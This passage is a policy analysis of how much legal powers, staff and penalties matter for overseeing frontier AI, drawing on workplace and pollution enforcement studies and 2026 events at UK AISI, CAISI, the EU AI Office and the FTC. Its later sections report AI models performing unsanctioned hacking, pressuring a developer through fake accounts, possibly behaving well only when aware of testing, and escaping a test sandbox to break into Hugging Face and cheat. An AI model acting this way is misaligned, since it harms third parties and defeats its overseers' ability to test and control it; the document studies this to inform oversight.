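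The study's title makes the design sound stronger than it was. According to a review by the US Department of Labor, the researchers did not know the full list of firms from which the agency had drawn its random sample, so they had to build a comparison group themselves. The Department therefore classed the study as nonexperimental and rated its causal evidence as "moderate". But the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

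The same three researchers later studied a real lottery, which a federal programme used to select workplaces for inspection from those with two to four times the average injury rate. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, summarises it in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. The study covered 13,251 establishments between 2001 and 2010. Serious injuries fell by 3% at the selected establishments over the year of selection and the next three years. Only about 80% of them were inspected, and the estimated effect of an inspection itself was a 4% reduction. The result narrowly missed statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.07 against the usual threshold of 0.05.

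The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reported that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. Part of the gap between 4% and 9% is probably because 24% of the establishments that lost the lottery were inspected within three years anyway, so a simple comparison understates the effect. Where the inspectors went mattered a great deal, as it did in Gujarat. The researchers estimated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending the same number of inspectors to better-chosen workplaces.

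These studies varied staff effort but not penalties. All the inspectors could cite and fine employers, so we can't tell from the results what visitors without that authority would have achieved. Levine listed three possible reasons for the improvement in California: firms fixed a problem that had led to a violation, learned something from the inspector, or became more aware of safety. Advice alone might achieve the second and third, but a firm might be less willing to pay for repairs if nobody could force it to. The California study also didn't measure whether the threat of inspection made other firms safer, so it may have missed part of the benefit.

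### Fines that neighbouring mills notice

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied penalties more directly, using records from 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills discharged waste into rivers under permits that limited two common types of pollution. Regulators carried out 2,132 inspections and recorded 423 violations, but imposed only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000. They also took 44 formal actions that carried no fine, such as orders and notices of noncompliance.

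A fine on one mill reduced the probability of violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. The other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill, and the difference was not statistically significant. Shimshack and Ward concluded that mills watch what happens to their neighbours and adjust their view of how tough the regulator is. The effect faded to about 27% in the second year, and that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

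The formal actions without fines had no detectable effect. An extra inspection reduced violations, but much less than an extra fine did. The study was observational, and regulators chose when to impose fines and may have become stricter in other ways at the same time. However, the researchers compared each mill with its own record in other years and allowed for national trends. A simple comparison of years that followed a fine with other years gave almost the same result, a 62% fall in violations.

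The response is surprisingly large, given that total fines came to about $2,700 per recorded violation, which is very little for a paper mill. Becker's model can explain the result only if the mills also feared something else. Shimshack and Ward suggest bad publicity, worse relations with the regulator and bigger fines for repeat offenders. The size of the fine also seemed to matter less than whether there was one. A 10% larger fine predicted only about a 1% greater fall in violations.

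Violations at the mills were unusually easy to detect, so this result does not show that penalties generally work better than inspectors. The law required each mill to measure its own pollution and report it every month, and managers who falsified a report could go to prison. As a result, the regulator learned of most violations from the mills themselves. This power to compel information replaced much of the work of inspectors, which probably helps to explain why an extra inspection added so little. Legal powers can therefore raise the chance of detection as well as the size of the penalty. Inspectors still had to check that the reports were honest, and the study cannot show what would have happened without inspections, because regulators had to visit each large mill at least once a year.

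*When and Why Do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) found that paper mills owned by larger firms were less sensitive to inspections and more sensitive to other enforcement actions. If the same is true of large AI developers, penalties may matter more for them than the average result suggests.

### One press release and 210 inspections

Publicity can have a similar effect to a fine. In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing a press release whenever it fined a workplace at least $40,000. It sent the releases to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. An employer fined $39,000 therefore usually avoided a press release, although its violations were probably about as serious as those of an employer fined $41,000. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to separate the effect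 of publicity from that of the violation.

After a press release, other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries. *Study: OSHA Violation Press Releases Increase Compliance*, in the trade magazine JLC, puts the improvement in compliance at 73%. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need another 210 inspections to achieve the same improvement. Arnold Ventures puts the average cost of an inspection in the federal lottery at $3,400, so 210 inspections would take about $700,000 of inspectors' work.

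Every press release in Johnson's study announced a fine, which followed an inspection that the employer could not simply refuse. Johnson varied the publicity, while inspection and punishment continued on both sides of the cutoff. The study therefore shows that publicity can multiply the effect of existing powers, but it leaves open whether a critical report from a body that cannot punish would deter anyone.

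Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly responses from their workers. Enforcement therefore depended partly on other people's reactions, which can weaken for reasons a regulator can't control. In an article about the study, the American Economic Association suggested that the decline of unions and local newspapers might make press releases less effective, though social media might replace some of the lost attention. The people most harmed by an unsafe AI model may be neither the developer's employees nor its customers, so they may have no way to put pressure on the developer.

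### Whether staff and penalties strengthen each other

| Study | What varied | What stayed much the same | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues | Staff effort, and the regulator's choice of targets | Penalties | Compliance rose slightly |
| Levine | Staff effort | Penalties | 9.4% fewer injuries |
| Shimshack and Ward | Use of fines | Monthly reporting by mills | About two-thirds lower chance of violations in the next year |
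| Johnson | Publicity | Size of fine, close to the cutoff | 73% better compliance at other workplaces |

The results in the last column can't be used to rank the methods, because injuries and broken rules are different outcomes, and the fines and press releases affected many workplaces at once. None of the four studies varied staff and penalties together, so none directly tested whether the two are complements. A researcher could do so by randomly assigning factories to four groups: ordinary enforcement, twice the inspections, twice the fines, or both. Staff and penalties would be complements if doubling both achieved more than the sum of the two separate gains.

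The nearest substitute for such an experiment is a comparison of many studies. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined 12 studies and found that inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury. The two newest studies alone gave a fall of 11%. Results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular inspectorate. Schubert and colleagues also examined why some inspections achieved more than others. Several studies found that enforcement worked better with high penalties but not with low ones, and that inspections were more effective if they led to an order.

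This supports the view that penalties make inspectors more productive, although the comparisons are not random. For example, an inspector may issue orders mainly to firms that ignore milder requests. One American study in the review found that more inspections and advisory visits were associated with fewer deaths, but higher average penalties were not. Other studies found that firms adopted more safety measures when managers also got a separate advice session after the inspection. Staff with legal powers seem to do better when they also explain what to fix, which Becker's model would not predict.

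The review also gives a reason to distrust headcount as a measure of the chance of detection. Germany's state labour inspectorates went from 3,600 inspectors in 1991 to 2,257 in 2023, a fall of 37%, but their company inspections fell by 79%, from 624,014 to 133,564. The average inspector did about 173 inspections a year in 1991 and about 59 in 2023. One cause may be that inspectors have taken on other duties, such as product safety, which by one estimate now take up 40% of their capacity. Some visits may also have become longer and more thorough.

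### From routine violations to rare disasters

The evidence on workplaces and paper mills concerns events that happen often. A regulator can see whether injuries fall from one year to the next, and firms can see whether their neighbours are penalized for breaking the rules. If an AI disaster happened once in thirty years, regulators and firms would have little to learn from. The paper mills' response to a fine shrank by more than half in the second year, so a regulator that punished firms only after disasters would probably lose most of its deterrent effect long before the next one.

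Deterrence also works best on deliberate choices. Shimshack and Ward say that the mills' violations mostly reflected decisions about production, maintenance and how closely staff paid attention, and rarely resulted from equipment failures. An AI company might cause a disaster through an ability that nobody knew its model had. A fine for the disaster would give the company a reason to look for such abilities, but no guidance on where to look. Skilled testers might help more, if they had access to the model.

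The findings apply better to what companies must do before anything goes wrong. A regulator can check every few months whether a company has run the required tests, reported its near misses and protected its model weights. It can fine a company that has not, and rival companies can take notice. This is fairly similar to the monthly reports and occasional fines that worked on the paper mills. However, fewer companies would learn from each fine, because only a handful build the most advanced AI models. Shimshack and Ward left out states with fewer than four large mills, partly because they wanted to study effects on neighbouring mills.

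Better compliance with such duties would also reduce the danger only as far as the required tests were effective, and no study of injuries or river pollution can show how effective they are.

A reduction that would be excellent for workplace injuries may also be too small for a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 1% a year. If a regulator achieved the same 9% reduction as the Californian inspectors, the chance would fall to 0.91%. Even if the regulator matched the two-thirds fall that followed a fine on a paper mill, the chance of disaster over ten years would still be about 3%. A government that thought this too high would also want someone with the legal power to halt a dangerous release.

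## What AI institutes have obtained without legal powers

New legal powers would add little to AI oversight if companies already showed government testers every important model and fixed every serious fault the testers found. UK AISI and CAISI cannot demand access or order fixes, so their records give some idea of how close companies come to doing this voluntarily. Companies have given UK AISI more access than its critics in 2024 expected, including to unreleased models with some safety filters turned off. But in September 2026, a request from the White House was enough to interrupt that access.

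### Which models UK AISI has tested

UK AISI's first technical blog post reported results from tests in April 2024 of models already on the market, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Later that year, it worked with its American counterpart to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. For a while, these were the only two models for which it had published performance tests, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute*.

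The AI Security Institute had evaluated more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. That total combines tests done before and after release, so it does not show how often companies gave the institute time to find faults before release. Until the end of 2025, the institute had shared its results mainly with companies and other parts of government.

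Some of the access goes well beyond what a paying customer gets. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, it could turn off the classifiers that block requests and actions connected with hacking, so testers could see what the model would attempt without them. The institute had similar access for the tests in its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In those tests, models tried to break into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted weakness, and both Astra models succeeded.

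| Model | Release | UK AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Various public models | By April 2024 | After release |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | Before release |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | Before release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | None before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Before release, with cyber classifiers off |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly none before release |
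| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | With cyber safeguards off; results published 1 December |

### How the White House interrupted the tests

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, the company had never bypassed the institute before. Only American organisations could use the model at first, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access. In the same week, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the institute had tested.

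The explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the policy applied to every new frontier model and was meant to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. GPT-6 Astra is hard to reconcile with that policy, unless American officials had already finished reviewing it. Two days before Politico's report, the companies had released three more models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

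The White House reversed its decision by 11 October. The reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, drew on a Telegraph report that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied privately for the change. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was 40 days when measured from the release of Mythos 5.1.

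UK AISI was no smaller or less skilled than before when it lost access in September, so its resources cannot explain the loss. Its size and skill may have helped it regain access, because Narayan could argue that its tests were useful to the Americans too. But a minister had to make that argument to a foreign government, and the institute could not have gone to court if Narayan had failed.

A British law requiring access would have made the interruption harder for the US government to bring about, but could not have ruled it out. Butcher describes the American decision as an order, while Stan describes it as a request. A company could have answered a request by pointing to its legal duties in Britain. But the US government had used export controls against two Anthropic models in June and could have done so again. Anthropic would then have had to obey the American order and either break British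 law or stay out of the British market.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that UK AISI rely less on early access. They suggest that it set requirements for government buyers, research ways to trace what AI agents do, and help British firms that test AI systems. This work would continue if early access were interrupted again. It would not replace pre-release testing, because the British government would not learn from it what an unreleased American model could do.

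### What companies changed after the tests

Companies have fixed many of the faults that government testers found. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic and OpenAI said in September 2025 that researchers from the British and American institutes had found previously unknown vulnerabilities and methods of attack during about a year of work with the companies. OpenAI wrote that the American testers combined two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. This let them take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic wrote that one of the attacks had led it to redesign part of its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw.

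Britain's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before they went on sale, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite its parent department's annual report. The institute's 2025 review gives a much larger figure, 62,000, from an exercise it ran with the security company Gray Swan to attack AI agents. The two counts are not comparable, because thousands of successful attacks may exploit the same weakness. Neither figure measures how many faults companies fixed.

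A better sign of progress is how long it takes to defeat a model's safeguards. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, UK AISI measured the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests. Between two generations of models, the time rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says companies use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards. The companies also employ their own testers and have commercial reasons to prevent embarrassing misuse, so UK AISI can claim only part of the credit. Its experts could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested, according to Computer Weekly.

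Most of the repairs that companies have described cost them much less than a delayed launch would have. In none of these accounts did a company postpone or cancel a model because government testers objected to it. This is weak evidence that companies would refuse, since the testers may never have asked, but there is no public evidence yet that companies would agree, which would be the hardest test of voluntary cooperation.

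Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the UK AI Security Institute ran simulated security tests to see whether the model would attack targets it had no permission to touch. Astra did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models, for example by trying to insert malicious code into software that other people rely on. The institute published the findings on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). OpenAI had a reasonable defence, because the testers had switched off classifiers that it designed to block such behaviour and that would be on in the public product. But OpenAI itself decided whether the classifiers made the model safe enough to sell.

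*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability in which an overseer must be able to see what a company does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences if the justification is poor. UK AISI could see Astra's behaviour and tell the public about it. It could not require OpenAI to justify itself or impose consequences for a poor justification, except through bad publicity.

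### What the testers still cannot settle

Even with generous access, testers can be unsure how to interpret their results. During a UK AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested and that newer models behaved better, but disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested.

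This matters because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test may be just as dangerous in use. Prompting the model is a poor way to tell the two explanations apart. Records of how Anthropic had trained the newer models might help, and an institute with the power to compel information could demand them. But Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve the problem. If that is right, testers need better science as well as better access, and more money for researchers would do more to solve the problem than a new statute.

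UK AISI also made a mistake despite its skilled staff and good access. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the institute was one of several organisations whose agents had acted in unintended ways during the summer. UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. After detecting the problem, it stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It is now adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet use. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents, though no British law required them to.

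### The American centre loses its directors and its public voice

The American institute also started with voluntary agreements. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The ChatGPT Agent repair shows that a small team could find serious faults under such an agreement. The institute's difficulties in 2026 had more to do with its place in the government than with companies refusing access.

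ABC News reported that officials hired a new director for the centre in April and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, which houses the centre, has since served as its acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its assessments of models.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the arrangement could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because in June CAISSI had the expertise while other officials had the power to restrict Anthropic's models. By July the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding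 who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Closer contact might at least let someone who understands the tests advise the people making those decisions.

Relying on informal arrangements makes an institute less independent. CAISI, unlike the NTSB, is moving closer to the office it would need to criticise. Informal arrangements are also hard for outsiders to check, because no published order specifies who can change a finding.

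The government has also kept private how it expects companies to test their models. According to CBS News, it finalised a voluntary framework for this in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September. Because outsiders have not seen the terms, they cannot blame a company for breaking them.

The administration has since sounded firmer. Its new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Whether this is a legal duty depends on what happens to a company that does not report an incident.

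### What Congress might give the centre

A bill to write the centre into law passed the House science committee unanimously on 25 June 2026. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the current allocation, and rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. An authorisation only sets what Congress may spend, so a later budget could provide less. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes arguments over the centre's money and a cap on how many technical experts it could hire, but mentions no power to demand a model or punish a company.

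Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million insufficient. He offered amendments to raise the figure to $100 million and remove the hiring cap, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee also approved bills for voluntary guidelines on documenting AI models and for a voluntary programme to track their flaws.

The bill could still be useful without new powers. A centre created by statute is harder for an administration to close or underfund than one created by executive decision. Congress could also require the centre to publish its findings, which would address the most visible failure of 2026 without placing any obligation on companies. However, its testers would still depend on the companies' goodwill.

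Two broader proposals might do more. A draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan combines a statute for the centre with safety rules for frontier models, but it would also override many state AI laws. If the federal rules were weaker than the state laws they replaced, the centre would gain a firmer legal basis, but American governments as a whole would lose power over AI companies. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the act to cover the containment of models, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. A containment rule would put a duty on companies, but someone would still need the power to check compliance.

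In a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), campaigners said that voluntary measures were not enough. They wrote that companies' commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory independent audits and for federal law to leave states free to go further. The signatories campaign for regulation, but their description of voluntary commitments is accurate.

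### What the Federal Trade Commission could demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can legally compel companies to provide information. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

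CAISSI could have asked for the same documents, but the companies could have declined. The FTC used its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, which Congress gave it long before chatbots existed. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that Anthropic had warned the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models. Companies have not usually described their dealings with CAISSI this way.

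The FTC can find out whether a company misled customers about its safeguards, or what managers knew about an incident. But it has no mandate to test every new model for dangerous abilities, and a model could help someone build a weapon even if its developer never deceived a customer. The FTC's investigation shows that an American agency can obtain evidence about AI safety from an unwilling company, which the agency that employs the model testers cannot do. The investigation has not yet shown that the FTC can make AI safer.

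### Evaluators inside the companies

The deepest voluntary access has gone to private organisations rather than government institutes. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, used to work mostly from outside AI companies. When it assessed Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and ten business days to run its own tests. METR (2026) disclosed that it was not paid for the work and that Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) cites METR's findings to support the company's view that the model posed a low risk of automating AI research.

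In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares the staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

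| Arrangement | What the outsiders can see | Who sets the scope | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Mythos 5.1 | Company information, and the model for ten business days | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | Anthropic could edit; METR approved the final text |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Much of what an employee sees | Anthropic, by agreement | METR, with narrow redactions by Anthropic |
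| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Material within an agreed scope | OpenAI and each assessor | The assessor, with redactions and possible delays |
| FTC investigation | Documents and testimony it demands | The FTC, subject to the courts | The FTC, within confidentiality law |

The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. A bank examiner works for a regulator with a legal right to examine the bank, and the bank cannot end the examination because it dislikes the findings. Anthropic could presumably end METR's access, although doing so just before a critical report would look bad. The power to redact also matters, as Byrne's complaint about Anthropic suggests, because readers cannot judge whether a redaction was narrow without seeing the redacted text.

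These arrangements are still an advance. Six people who can talk to engineers and read internal documents may notice a problem that a hundred testers with access only to the model would miss, such as a manager ignoring a warning. A government that wanted similar access for its own institute could copy these arrangements and give its staff a legal right to stay.

### What the larger British budget bought

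With its larger budget, UK AISI has tested dozens of models, built its own simulated networks for cyber tests and studied with Anthropic how small amounts of corrupted data can affect a model's training. Several other countries' institutes, including the American one, use its open-source testing software, Inspect, so British money also improves other governments' tests. Companies keep working with UK AISI, probably in part because it has the expertise to find faults they want to know about.

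Funding is less helpful in explaining who gets access. In September 2026, the US government claimed the first look at new American models, although its institute was much smaller than Britain's. The government had export controls, and the companies were on its territory. This compares only two countries, and the American officials who reviewed the models may not all have worked for CAISI. Even so, a bigger British budget is unlikely to have persuaded Anthropic to ignore the White House.

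Budget also doesn't seem to explain why UK AISI publishes its assessments and CAISSI does not. CAISSI published assessments while it was small, then stopped. UK AISI published its criticism of GPT-6 Astra four days after the news that the White House wanted to keep new models from it. If Congress gave CAISSI the $100 million that Obernolte suggested, it could run better tests and perhaps keep a director longer, but it might still not publish the results.

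## What strong legal powers achieve with few staff

The EU AI Office can require companies to answer its questions, which UK AISI cannot, but the Office has far fewer staff to check the answers. Its first four months with full powers give an early indication of what legal authority achieves with few staff. Two older regulators have longer records. Ireland's data protection authority had large powers and a long queue of cases, and the leaders of an American consumer finance agency stopped most of its work while its statute stayed in force.

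### What the AI Act lets the Office do

The AI Act has placed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. In that time it held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with the companies and depended on their goodwill for anything more. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*, OpenAI offered the Commission access on its own initiative, while the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access.

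Four articles of the Act changed this on 2 August 2026, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a company's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Refusal is itself punishable, and the power applies wherever the company has its headquarters, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Office can therefore act against a company that doesn't respond without first proving that its model is dangerous.

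Article 92 lets the Office demand access to a model and evaluate it if the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk (a large-scale danger such as help with weapons or loss of human control). The Office may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, so its own headcount does not strictly limit how many models it can examine.

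Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company disobeys or breaks the underlying rules, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a powerful model and almost no sales can still be fined up to that amount.

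Of the five legal powers, the Office entirely lacks the power to license. Companies must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which gives it some warning, but a company can release a model before the Office finishes evaluating it.

### The people who have to use these powers

Stan counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in July, about a quarter of the Office. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a similar figure for everyone working on AI safety. The Office's other staff include lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI in European industry.

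The Commission announced 38 more staff on 31 July, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The new staff would double the evaluation unit if they all joined it, but ABC News describes a much wider job, including deepfakes and the labelling of AI-generated images. The Office can also consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

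Recruitment has been slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had attracted some well-regarded researchers, including one from UK AISI, but had not found a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. It has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as adviser. Pour Demain, a think tank, judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

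By the estimates Stein and colleagues collected, the unit's staff could run the four demanding tests on one to ten models a year if they did nothing else. OpenAI and Anthropic together released five notable models in September 2026 alone. The Office therefore has to choose which models to examine closely and rely on what companies report about the others.

### Four months of questions

The AI Office began by relying on what companies report. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

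The requests covered copyright and safety. Companies that had not published the required summary of their training data, or had not replied to informal questions about copyright, had to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to tell the Commission how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described these safety questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the recipients.

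The copyright requests are modest evidence that legal powers help, because some went to companies that had ignored informal requests. A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second request and then a fine. Writing one set of questions for 30 companies takes few people, although reading all the answers takes more.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Power used |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking by their models | None |
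| 24 August | First requests to more than 30 companies | Information (Article 91) |
| 14 October | Virkkunen confirmed that requests had gone out on security, outside evaluation and monitoring | Information (Article 91) |
| November | OpenAI and Anthropic answered a second round of questions | Information (Article 91) |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies | None yet |

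Accounts differ on when the first requests to OpenAI and Anthropic went out. The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) dates them to October, but the subjects that Virkkunen mentioned at a Dublin summit that month closely match the August questions, so she may have been describing the same requests. The Office sent the requests because it judged that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

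In a second, more pointed round of questions, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had replied by 24 November. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this the next day but would not say how many incidents there had been (黃, 2026, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*).

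By 6 December the Commission had announced no compulsory evaluation, no order to change or withdraw a model, and no fine. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. The formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Office has therefore used one of its four new powers, the one that needs the fewest people. A shortage of staff could explain why it hasn't used the others, but so could ordinary caution. Article 92 is written on the assumption that the Office will usually ask for information before it evaluates a model. A Commission official also told Tech Policy Press that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with companies (*Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*), which suggests that it would have started gently even with more staff.

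### What OpenAI reported and what it left out

Many of these questions stem from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a closed environment. Two models, including one called Sol, used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. A few days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during testing.

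The AI Act requires companies with the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the Office "without undue delay" and to describe how they are responding. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the Office and disclosed it publicly. Anthropic also informed EU officials about its incidents, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). The duty, which Britain lacked, took almost no staff to operate and was already in force, although the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it.

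Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post, according to 高. This could be true even though OpenAI reported to the Office, if the report arrived after the blog post or the Office did not share it with him. Either way, a report to the Office did not reach the people who wanted to hold it to account.

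Incidents that OpenAI did not report are a bigger problem. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May. They said the agents had looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the more serious allegation. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company had not filed a formal report. OpenAI also had not reported that its agents turned a German-language website into a makeshift discussion forum.

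OpenAI may not have broken the law in either case. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that searches for a weakness and fails to exploit it may cause none of these, although regulators would want to know about it, just as NASA wants to hear about near misses. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that similar future incidents might fall outside the duty.

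A second legal doubt is whether the Act covers any of the attacks that began during tests, since it exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not cover testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that it does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, and that Hugging Face has customers in the EU. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the Commission might treat the escapes as failures to assess risk. If a court agreed with Scannell, an evaluation unit with 360 staff would have no more authority over such tests than one with 36.

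Extra staff would help more with checking what companies say. According to Uuk, three campaign groups, supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, pointed out in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations and to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and withdrawals where necessary. Outsiders uncovered the RubyGems incident, and the Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who might reveal others. Finding unreported incidents this way needs few staff, but somebody still has to investigate each tip.

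### Ireland's large fines and long delays

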